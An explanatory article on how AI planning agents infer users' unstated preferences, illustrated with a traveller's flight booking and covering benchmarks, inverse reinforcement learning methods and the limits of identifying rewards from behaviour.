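# How AI planning agents learn preferences that users do not state

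## What does a planning agent need to know that its user does not say?

A planning agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It may be a classical planner that searches a formal model of a task, a robot in a kitchen, or a language model that can search websites and make bookings. People usually describe only part of what they want when they give an agent a task. The agent has to learn the rest from what the person did before, how they change a draft, or how they answer its questions.

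Suppose Ana asks an agent to book a flight that gets her to Lisbon before Friday's meeting and costs at most €300. She does not mention that she dislikes leaving before 8:00, though her past bookings suggest it. The agent finds two flights that meet her conditions. The cheaper one leaves at dawn and the other leaves mid-morning, and the agent cannot choose between them from her request alone.

Ana's goal is to be in Lisbon before the meeting. The €300 cap is a stated constraint, a requirement the user has expressed and that a plan either meets or breaks. Her dislike of early departures is an implicit preference, which the agent must infer because she has not mentioned it in the current request. It is also a soft preference, one that makes a plan better or worse without making it unacceptable. If the dawn flight were the only one left, Ana would presumably still take it.

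Whether a preference is implicit is separate from whether it is soft, meaning that a plan can miss it and still be acceptable. Someone who writes "a window seat if possible" has stated a soft preference, while a traveller who uses a wheelchair may not mention a requirement that every plan must meet. Some benchmarks assign a number to how soft a preference is. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of simulated flight and hotel bookings, a plan that misses a preference still earns between 0.3 and 0.7 of the credit for it.

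The remaining terms need a little notation. A state *s* is the situation at one moment: which flights are on sale, what the agent has booked so far. An action *a* is something the agent can do there, such as running a search, paying, or asking Ana a question. A trajectory ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a sequence of states and actions:

ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

An executed booking is a trajectory, and so is the record of a booking Ana made herself. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. A reward function ranks states, actions or whole plans by giving each a number. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines reward over whole trajectories, so r(ξ) is how good the plan ξ is for the user. If F is the set of trajectories that satisfy everything Ana stated, the agent should pick the trajectory in F with the highest r(ξ).

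Ana's request fixes F and leaves *r* almost entirely open. A crude version of her reward function might be

r(ξ) = −price(ξ) − w · early(ξ)

where early(ξ) is 1 if the flight leaves before 8:00 and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the extra fare, in euros, that she would accept to avoid an early start. If *w* is larger than the price difference between the two flights, she is better off with the later one. The agent does not know *w*.

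Without *w*, the agent still has to book something, so it chooses according to the model's own preferences. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured these preferences by giving 28 language models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels and estimating how much price, quality and brand affected each model's picks. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at a mean of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a much smaller model, booked at $393. Models from the same family also differed. One more point of review score was worth about $107 in GPT-5.4's choices and about $500 in those of the smallest model in its family, though these dollar values shift with the format of the question. Five of the 28 models chose the first hotel listed nearly every time. More capable models chose more consistently, but that does not help Ana much, because they were still not following her preferences.

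### Why requests are incomplete

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known explanation of why speakers leave things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) summarizes his view that conversation rests on a Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the exchange requires at that point. Under this principle, two maxims of quantity require speakers to be as informative as necessary and no more. In Grice's example, a driver mentions being low on petrol, and another speaker replies that there is a station around the corner. Although the other speaker doesn't say the station is open, the driver concludes that it is, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant.

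Requests likewise leave out what the listener already knows. An assistant who had booked Ana's travel for ten years would know how she feels about early flights, and she would sound odd repeating it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together do not determine one intended sequence of actions. The same request can therefore be complete for her assistant but underspecified for an agent that has just started working for her. The web tasks in *AdaptArena* (2026) are designed to depend on context in this way. Reviewers checked by hand that each task is ambiguous without the user's history and solvable once the agent has inferred the relevant preference from it.

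However, a user's history does not contain everything an agent needs. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 incomplete phone tasks for one invented user with 3,051 logged events, and labels every missing detail by where an agent could find it. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" omits the restaurant, the time and the size of the party, and past reservations reveal only the restaurant. Ana's record shows that she dislikes dawn departures, but not whether she needs to check a suitcase this time, so the agent has to ask.

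Nearly everybody shares certain other unstated requirements. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user does not mean active projects or files with no backup. An agent can infer this from general knowledge of people, but it cannot infer Ana's preference about 8:00 that way, because plenty of travellers are happy to leave at dawn.

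People also omit things because they do not yet have the words or the knowledge. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that writes research reports. They examined 203 cases where a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% lacked precise terminology and 33% lacked preferences about the answer itself. These figures show what people add after seeing an answer, but they do not show how often requests in general are incomplete, because the sample is tiny and includes only questions that the researchers chose to rephrase.

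Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *UserBench* that users often hint at what they want instead of stating it, and they built simulated travellers who do the same. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight says only that their schedule is tight and that they like to minimise transit time.

Sometimes a user doesn't state a preference because they haven't formed one yet. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference while someone is asking them about it. In one study, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They would lose some chips if either bet failed. The gamblers then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher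 price on the other one, so which bet they preferred depended on how the experimenters asked.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit this result as applied to economics, but the reversals still occurred. Later researchers eliminated them, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

If a planning agent asks Ana how much she would pay to avoid a dawn departure, she may make up a value of *w* on the spot, and her choice between two actual flights may imply a different one. A frequent flyer's dislike of early starts may be steadier than a gambler's view of an unfamiliar bet, because she has made similar choices before and experienced the results, but the casino experiments do not settle whether it is.

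Having Ana write everything down would not be enough either. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave language models prompts with between 1 and 19 requirements, and performance fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably cope with longer lists. In the same experiments, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. But the result varied with the wording of the rest of the prompt, and large drops in performance after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

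### How travellers and travel agents bring preferences to light

*How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight travellers and nine professional travel agents about how they plan trips. The constraints and preferences they described came from three sources, including the destination and the traveller. One traveller moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season at her destination. Personal preferences could differ sharply between people in similar positions. Of two travellers returning to a city they knew, one wanted to revisit old places and the other wanted to avoid them.

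The last source was the plan itself. A traveller who had told an AI tool that he liked museums objected when it scheduled four museum visits in three days. Each visit matched his stated interest, but he disliked the combination. Scoring each booking separately would miss his complaint, which is a good reason to define the reward function over whole trajectories, as Jeon and colleagues do.

Sun and colleagues distinguish eleven things that people do with constraints and preferences. Four establish what they are: specifying, discovering, inferring and refining. Five apply them to a plan: visualising it, anchoring it on the most important items, explaining how its parts reflect what the traveller wants, evaluating whether each wish is realistic, and detecting conflicts. The remaining two, curating options and deferring decisions, deal with choices not yet made.

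Most software relies on users to specify what they want, but travellers struggled to do this. Travel agents' clients left intake forms incomplete or ignored them. One traveller said of using AI tools, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Many more preferences emerged when people looked at concrete options. A woman planning a trip to Japan began searching for places with autumn colour only after she saw a picture of red maple leaves. A mother who had filtered for child-friendly restaurants ruled one out after a reviewer described it as the noisiest they had ever been to. She had not thought of noise as a criterion until then.

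The travel agents have ways to learn what clients cannot state. One asks new clients about a memorable experience on an earlier trip. When a couple of them described a unique meal in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them and planned accordingly. Another responds to "hiking" by asking whether the client means a paved path or a dirt trail through the mountains. The agents also push back on impractical requests, such as a four-day trip to the Maldives, because the flights take up too much of the time.

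The two AI tools in the study, Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner, did little of this. One traveller asked to stay in the north of an unfamiliar destination but also listed a waterfall in the south. Gemini put the waterfall in the itinerary without mentioning the conflict. The fieldwork took place in the summer of 2024, with about half an hour on each tool, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer, although seventeen interviewees from the researchers' own networks and an industry catalogue are a weak basis for general claims.

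### What an agent can learn from

The question about Paris draws on one kind of evidence, and an agent can have several. Jeon and colleagues interpret each kind as a choice the person made from a set of options. Because people tend to pick what they value, the choice is informative about *r*, and what an agent can learn from it depends on which options were in the set.

- Demonstrations: Ana books a trip herself while the agent records each step. She could have done it in any number of other ways, so one demonstration can rule out many candidate reward functions at once.
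- Past choices: the agent reads her old bookings. They can show a regularity, such as a run of departures after 8:00, and they show more if the agent also knows which flights she passed over.
- Comparisons: the agent shows her two itineraries and she picks one. This ranks the two, and it is uninformative about anything they have in common.
- Edits and corrections: she replaces the dawn flight in a draft with a later one. The new plan is better than the draft, and the part she changed indicates what was wrong with it.
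- Answers to questions: she tells the agent whether she has a suitcase. Only an answer can supply facts about the present occasion that left no trace in the past, provided that she knows the answer.

People also reveal their preferences without meaning to. Someone who switches a robot off in a panic has shown that whatever it was about to do was worse than doing nothing. Shoes lined up by a front door are also evidence, since somebody took the trouble to arrange them. To use this evidence, Jeon and colleagues assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better options, with probability proportional to the exponential of each option's value. An agent can then calculate how strongly a choice supports one candidate for *r* over another.

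### Three ways to book the wrong flight

An agent in Ana's case has three tasks, and it can fail at any one of them while succeeding at the other two. It has to learn her preference by estimating *r* from the evidence, plan with it by searching for the trajectory that scores best on that estimate, and respect what she stated by staying inside F during the search.

The agent may notice that Ana's past flights were mostly with one airline, conclude that she is loyal to it, and book that airline's dawn flight. It has then planned correctly for a preference she does not have. Or it may correctly infer that she dislikes early departures but miss the mid-morning flight because it searched only one airport. Or it may infer her preference correctly and search widely enough, but book a 9:30 departure for €340 because it estimates that she would gladly pay €40 more to sleep longer. This agent has treated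 the price cap as a cost in *r* that it can trade against comfort, when Ana gave it as a boundary of F.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the first two tasks for household robots. The agent first finds the most probable preference given the demonstrations, the instruction and the current surroundings, then finds the most probable action sequence given that preference. The two steps are worth scoring separately because the agents planned much better when they were given the preference than when they had to infer it.

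Ning and colleagues scored the operations a task requires, such as making a restaurant reservation, separately from the choices that depend on the user, because such differences can't be seen in a single success rate. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents they tested, scored 91.6% on the operations but completed only 47.7% of tasks in full. It chose correctly for 76.3% of the details that could be determined from the history and 51.3% of those that only the user could supply. A task counts as complete only if it passes every criterion, which lowers the completion rate. The test is also a narrow one for personalisation because it used only one invented user. Even so, most of the shortfall came from choosing for the user rather than from operating the phone.

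In eleven of the 130 tasks, the user asks for something that conflicts with their habit. In one example, a user who normally orders the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip. Even an agent that has learned the habit perfectly would order the wrong car if it followed the habit here.

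## How can an agent infer preferences from what a user does?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out a person's reward function by looking for one that would explain their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a reward function and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy that scores well on it.

Most IRL methods take two inputs. The first is a Markov decision process without the rewards: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The second is a record of what the person did. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the person's complete policy is usually unavailable, since nobody has a list of what a driver would do in every possible situation, while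 recordings of actual driving are much easier to get. The output is a reward function, or a probability for each of many candidate reward functions. The agent then plans with this output as if the user had written it down.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that copying a person's actions without learning a reward function fails in highway driving, because the traffic is different each time. Booking flights has the same problem. If Ana has booked the same 10:15 flight ten times and the airline cancels it, an agent that only copies her has no booking to copy. An agent that has learned how she weighs money against sleep can still rank the remaining flights.

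Abbeel and Ng compared copying an expert's moves with inferring the expert's rewards on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave a reward. The copying agent repeated the expert's move wherever it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The agent that inferred rewards came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying agent needed.

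### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out their condition. Call the action that the policy takes in each state a₁, let R be the list of rewards for all the states, and let P with a subscript be the table of transition probabilities under that action. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

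(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they keep following the policy. So the condition requires the next states under a₁ to be, on average, at least as valuable as those under any other action.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every policy optimal. Many less trivial reward functions pass too. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and added two criteria to deal with it. The best action should be better than the second best by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small and mostly zero. A linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can find the reward function that does best on both.

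Suppose Ana passes over a €150 flight at 6:00 and books a €200 flight at 10:00. Under the crude reward function above, r(ξ) = −price(ξ) − w · early(ξ), her choice is optimal for any *w* of at least €50, so it fits €51 and €500 equally well. The later flight's reward is higher by w − 50, so the first criterion favours the largest *w* that the program may consider, while the penalty on large rewards favours a smaller one. The estimate then depends mostly on how heavy a penalty the programmer picked. If Ana ever takes the 6:00 flight at the same two prices, only *w* = 50 makes both of her choices optimal.

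Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, add two practical objections. The method needs a good estimate of the whole optimal policy, which is hard to get if the person rarely visits some states. In some problems, every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no gap to maximise.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the question of which reward function is the right one. They describe each state by *k* features φ(s), such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(s) with unknown weights θ. The features that a policy π can expect to accumulate are

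μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

and the value of the policy is θ · μ(π). If the agent's policy accumulates nearly the same features as the expert's, it must be nearly as good by the expert's standards, whatever the weights are (provided that they are not too large).

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until the margin falls below a tolerance. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations that is enough both grow only a little faster than the number of features. In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced every style.

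This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a personal assistant. Suppose Ana takes the later flight on three trips out of four. Abbeel and Ng's method allows the agent to match that average by tossing a weighted coin before each booking, so that it avoids dawn flights three times in four and otherwise books the cheapest flight. The agent would take as many early flights as Ana does on average, but could easily take them on the wrong trips, because the coin toss ignores the €150 she saved on her one dawn flight.

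### Working out how probable each preference is

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that behaviour usually contains too little information for a single answer. Their method starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it on the person's actions using Bayes' theorem. To do that, it needs the probability of each action under each candidate, and for this they assume a Boltzmann-rational person. When someone picks one option ξ from a set C, the model gives

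P(ξ | r, C) = exp(α r(ξ)) / Σ exp(α r(ξ′))

where the sum runs over every option ξ′ in C. The number α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they almost always take the best one.

The Lisbon flights make a small worked example. Take two hypotheses about Ana, with α = 1:

- Hypothesis 1: she cares only about price, and her utility is −price/50.
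- Hypothesis 2: her utility is −price/50, minus 2 if the flight leaves before 8:00. This amounts to *w* = €100.

Under the first hypothesis, the €200 flight at 10:00 is worth −4 to Ana and the €150 flight at 6:00 is worth −3, so the probability that she picks the later flight is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻³), or 0.27. Under the second hypothesis, the later flight is still worth −4 but the 6:00 flight is worth −5, so the probability is 0.73. Ana picks the later flight. If the agent began with even odds, it should now give the second hypothesis a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. Each further choice of this kind multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so after three choices in total the odds are 20 to 1 and the probability is 0.95.

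How much the agent learns from a choice depends on what Ana turned down:

| Ana's choice | Probability under hypothesis 1 | Probability under hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 2 afterwards, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| €160 at 10:00 over €150 at 6:00 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| €200 at 10:00 over €150 at 6:00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| €250 at 10:00 over €150 at 6:00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| €150 at 6:00 over €200 at 10:00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

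Choosing a later flight that costs €10 more is weak evidence that a user dislikes early mornings, because even someone with no preference about mornings would choose it nearly half the time. Paying €100 more is much stronger evidence.

The calculation treats the three choices as independent. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming the person follows the same policy throughout. If Ana's three bookings were one decision she repeated out of habit, 0.95 is too high.

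The agent can act while it is still unsure which hypothesis is right. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it minimizes its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. After Ana's first choice, the average *w* is 0.73 × €100, or €73, so the agent should book the later flight whenever it costs less than €73 extra. After three choices, the threshold rises to €95.

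The agent can also start with an uneven prior. If four in five travellers dislike dawn flights, it can start with a probability of 0.8 that the user does too, and a single choice can raise that to 0.92. Ramachandran and Amir tried several priors, including one for adventure games that assumes similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are close to zero.

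All these numbers depend on α, which the agent doesn't know. If Ana were three times as consistent (α = 3), one choice would shift the agent's estimate as much as three do here. At α = 0.1, one choice would move the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.52. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore put a prior on α as well and infer it together with the rewards. In their experiments, they recovered the preferences of demonstrators who acted suboptimally, and the resulting policies satisfied those preferences better than the demonstrators had. An agent that learns Ana's reward function, rather than copying her choices along with her mistakes, can sometimes book a better trip than she would have found herself.

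### When one choice leads to another

So far Ana has picked one of two flights. A real booking takes several steps, and most of them have no value in themselves. Nobody enjoys searching a second airport. The reason to do it is what might turn up, so its value depends on what Ana expects to find and what she would do next. For sequences like this, Ramachandran and Amir replace the value of an option with Q*(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards:

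Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next action a′.

Suppose Ana has found only the €150 dawn flight. She can book it or search again, which takes a little effort (say 0.1) and has an even chance of finding the €200 flight at 10:00. This example ignores discounting. If she cares only about price, finding the later flight doesn't help her, so searching is worth −3.1 against −3 for booking, and she searches with probability 0.48. If she dislikes early starts, the dawn flight is worth −5 and the later one −4. Searching is then worth their average less the effort, or −4.6, and she searches with probability 0.60. Her click on "search again" therefore raises the probability that she dislikes early starts from 0.50 to 0.56 before she has booked anything.

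To get these figures, the agent had to plan the rest of the booking twice, once for each hypothesis. It also had to know what Ana believed. If she had been sure that no other flights existed, the click would have been equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent would have learned nothing from it.

Modelling choices one step at a time also introduces a distortion. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates it with a road map in which three equally good routes run from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A driver who picks at random between equally good actions at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A model built from single actions therefore assigns the three routes different probabilities, although the driver values them equally. For Ana, the strength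 of the evidence would depend on how an airline had arranged its menus.

Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole trajectories instead. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the model to match the features of the demonstrations on average. Many distributions over trajectories do this, and from these they take the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is

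P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where f(ξ) adds up the features along the trajectory and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann model again, now with complete trajectories as the options, and it gives the three routes a third each.

The agent finds θ by repeated correction. It computes which features the current weights predict, subtracts these from the features it observed, and shifts the weights in the direction of the difference. Suppose Ana chose between the €200 and €150 flights four times and took the dawn flight once. If the agent holds the weight on price fixed, the prediction matches her record when *w* is about €105. If she never took the dawn flight, no value of *w* matches her record exactly, and *w* grows without limit because a larger *w* always makes that record slightly more probable. With small samples, the method needs a prior or a penalty on large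 weights, similar to those in the earlier methods.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver actually drove. The figure was 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77.3% for one that used single-action probabilities, as Ramachandran and Amir do. So most of the improvement came from learning what drivers like, and less came from fixing the distortion that single-action probabilities introduce. The model learned one set of weights for all the drivers. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that it would be easy to personalise by watching a single user, but this experiment didn't test that.

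When the results of actions are uncertain, the 2008 method treats luck as part of the person's behaviour, which biases it towards risk-taking. A later version by Ziebart and colleagues, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats this version as the standard form of the probabilistic approach.

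### What the planner costs

Inferring preferences takes a lot of computation when it involves planning, because the agent has to plan again for every reward function it considers. Rawat and Rust state that the computation needed for one step of policy iteration, a standard exact planning method, is proportional to the cube of the number of states. If a booking is described by six variables with ten levels each, there are a million states, and one step takes about 10¹⁸ operations unless the problem has some structure to exploit. Adding a seventh variable with ten levels would multiply the number of operations by a thousand.

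Researchers have found several ways to pay less:

- Reuse the last plan. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring reward functions and repairs the previous optimal policy in a few steps instead of planning from scratch. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler whose individual steps are much simpler. It scales better than PolicyWalk and also works when states are continuous.
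- Use behaviour in place of the plan. The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that one can estimate from data how often people take each action in each state, and treat these frequencies as the person's future behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the heavy computation then happens once, at the start. The estimates are less precise, because the frequencies are noisy.
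- Plan only roughly. Guided Cost Learning, from 2016, runs just a few rounds of planning for each change in the reward function. It also uses a neural network to learn the features, which earlier methods needed a person to specify.
- Learn from recorded transitions. Some newer methods never build a model of the environment. They use records of what followed each action, so they need plenty of records.

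Demonstrations also take effort to provide, but prior knowledge helps. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, the agent needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which of the 64 features affected the reward. Similarly, an agent that already knows from other travellers that departure time, price and layovers matter only has to learn how much weight Ana gives each one.

An agent might also get such knowledge from its own earlier training. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that reinforcement-learning agents pick up information about the preferences of people in their environment without being trained to, and that a preference predictor can learn from less data by extracting this information. The paper leaves more complex environments to future work.

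### What a lived-in room can tell an agent

An agent can learn about a person's preferences even if it has never seen the person act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have already arranged their home to suit themselves before a robot arrives. They can easily forget to tell the robot about preferences that the home already satisfies.

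Their algorithm builds on maximum causal entropy IRL, but it has only a single state to work with. It therefore considers all the pasts that could have produced that state and adds up their probabilities under each candidate reward function:

P(s | r) = Σ P(past | r), over every past that ends in *s*

Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. Suppose the carpet shows no wear, and a single crossing would have marked it. Suppose also that residents cross the carpet on half of their trips if they don't care about it, and on one trip in ten if they do. After one trip, a clean carpet is 1.8 times as likely if they care as if they don't. After twenty trips, it is more than 100,000 times as likely. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how long people have lived there, which the robot has to know or assume.

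Shah and colleagues found that their algorithm could infer which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised, in small environments designed to show this. A real kitchen could have reached its current state in far more ways, and nobody chose some of its features. A booking agent could try to infer Ana's preferences from her calendar in the same way, but an absence of meetings before 9:30 might mean either that she dislikes mornings or that her colleagues do.

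### Economists have been solving the same problem

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. They wanted to predict how people would respond to policies that no government had tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. Researchers inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of much lower taxes. A planning agent does something similar when it predicts what Ana would think of a flight she has never seen.

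The two fields derive almost the same mathematics from different assumptions. In the economists' model, Ana always picks the option she values most. Each option's value to her is Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for reasons that she knows and the observer doesn't. If these hidden terms follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice is exactly the Boltzmann formula. Maximum causal entropy IRL gets the same probabilities by assuming that people choose partly at random. Ramachandran and Amir's version differs slightly because it allows for errors in the current choice but computes each option's value as if the person will make no errors later.

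An agent can't use the formula to determine which explanation is true, although the difference matters in practice. If Ana books a dawn flight after a year of late ones, she may have made a mistake, which the agent could fairly point out. Or a friend may be on that flight, in which case the agent is missing a fact and would do better to ask.

In their August 2026 survey of these methods, Rawat and Rust say the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. A team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Neural networks have also extended the approach to text. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used the chapters of serialised fiction as states and inferred what makes readers pay for the next chapter.

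Both fields still share two problems. Planning takes a lot of computation, and different reward functions can produce identical behaviour, so a method has to add assumptions to choose between them. Rawat and Rust also note that there is little work on inferring rewards from people whose reasoning is limited, and that methods which do not model the environment rely on the unstated assumption that people's expectations are accurate.

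An agent like Ana's also has little data to learn from. Google's team had 110 million trips from many drivers, while Ana may have booked thirty flights in her life. The worked example reached 0.95 after three choices only because it allowed two hypotheses and one unknown preference. If the agent has to learn a dozen preferences at once, thirty bookings will leave many of them uncertain, and it will have to rely on what it knows about other travellers or ask her.

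## What can a user's behaviour not reveal?

The agent could learn some of what it does not know about Ana by observing more bookings, but no number of bookings would tell it everything, because different reward functions, or different reasons for a choice, can lead to the same bookings.

### Changes that leave every choice the same

Ana's behaviour fits a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, which is easy to discard, but it also fits other reward functions that are harder to discard because they resemble her real one.

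Two sets of values that differ only in scale can fit the same choices. If the agent doubles the value of every plan, the best plan is still the best. If Ana is Boltzmann-rational, doubling the values and halving α leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the agent cannot tell strong preferences that she follows carelessly from weak ones that she follows carefully. This is mostly harmless, because the extra fare *w* that she would pay to avoid an early start is a ratio of two weights, which rescaling doesn't change.

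Another way is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states where the task is over, and define a new reward function

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, R₂ might give Ana two points when she finds a mid-morning flight and take them back when she books something. Over a whole trajectory, the extra terms sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan that starts from the same state. R₂ therefore ranks the plans the same way R₁ does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

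Rewards can also shift between an action's possible outcomes without changing behaviour, as long as their average stays the same. Suppose Ana buys a ticket with a tight connection that she makes half the time. She might value making it at 10 and missing it at −10, or she might not care either way. Both average to zero, so both lead to the same bookings. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this redistribution in its catalogue of such changes. Rewards for outcomes that cannot happen can take any value, because they don't affect the average.

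### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether an ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce under unlimited observation, and let g(R) be whatever the agent wants to compute, such as the best plan. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For a user's behaviour to be enough to plan from, any two reward functions that it cannot separate must lead to the same plan. If Ana's behaviour is too ambiguous for this task, any summary that an agent computes from it is provably too ambiguous as well.

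Whether an agent needs to distinguish between a user's possible preferences depends on the conditions it will plan for. If Ana makes her connection half the time, it doesn't matter whether she values making it at 10 and missing it at −10, or both at zero, because the ticket is worth zero to her either way. If the airline improves and she makes it nine times in ten, the ticket is worth 8 to her in the first case and zero in the second.

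Rawat and Rust describe an extreme example in which an agent sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s). These rewards always fit the behaviour perfectly. In the earlier example, the Ana who dislikes early starts has found only a dawn flight, and searches again with probability 0.60 in the hope of a later one. The logarithms are −0.51 for searching and −0.91 for booking, so the rewards favour searching for its own sake. If all the later flights sell out, another search only wastes her time, but an agent that plans with these rewards will still search before it books.

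This function is her true reward plus a shaping term, averaged over the search results she used to expect. The averaging causes the failure because it ties the rewards to the old timetable. Rawat and Rust report a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot. An imitation method whose reward had come to depend on the training conditions failed completely once the experimenters disabled two legs. With a method that learns the shaping term separately and removes it, the robot developed a crawling gait. The second method's guarantee holds only if actions have predictable results and the reward depends on the state alone.

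### Watching someone in more than one situation

A new situation can distinguish between reward functions that predicted the same behaviour in the old one. If Ana stops searching once the later flights have sold out, she doesn't enjoy searching. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an agent can recover a person's reward function up to a constant if it sees them act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. The result applies to people who choose partly at random, as maximum causal entropy methods assume. A second discount factor helps because the shaping term contains γ, so a change to the reward function that cancels out at one value of γ generally doesn't at another.

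*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that a learner who can freely choose the environments needs only a handful to remove all the ambiguity that observation can remove. If the choice is restricted, a simple greedy algorithm extracts close to the maximum possible information from a fixed number of environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers two or three experts who share a reward function but act under different conditions, and whose behaviour always leaves one degree of freedom in that function undetermined.

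Ana's agent is in a weaker position because it cannot choose her environments or change how patient she is. It can compare her business trips with her holidays, but these proofs require the reward function to stay the same across environments, and Ana's changes because her employer pays for the business trips.

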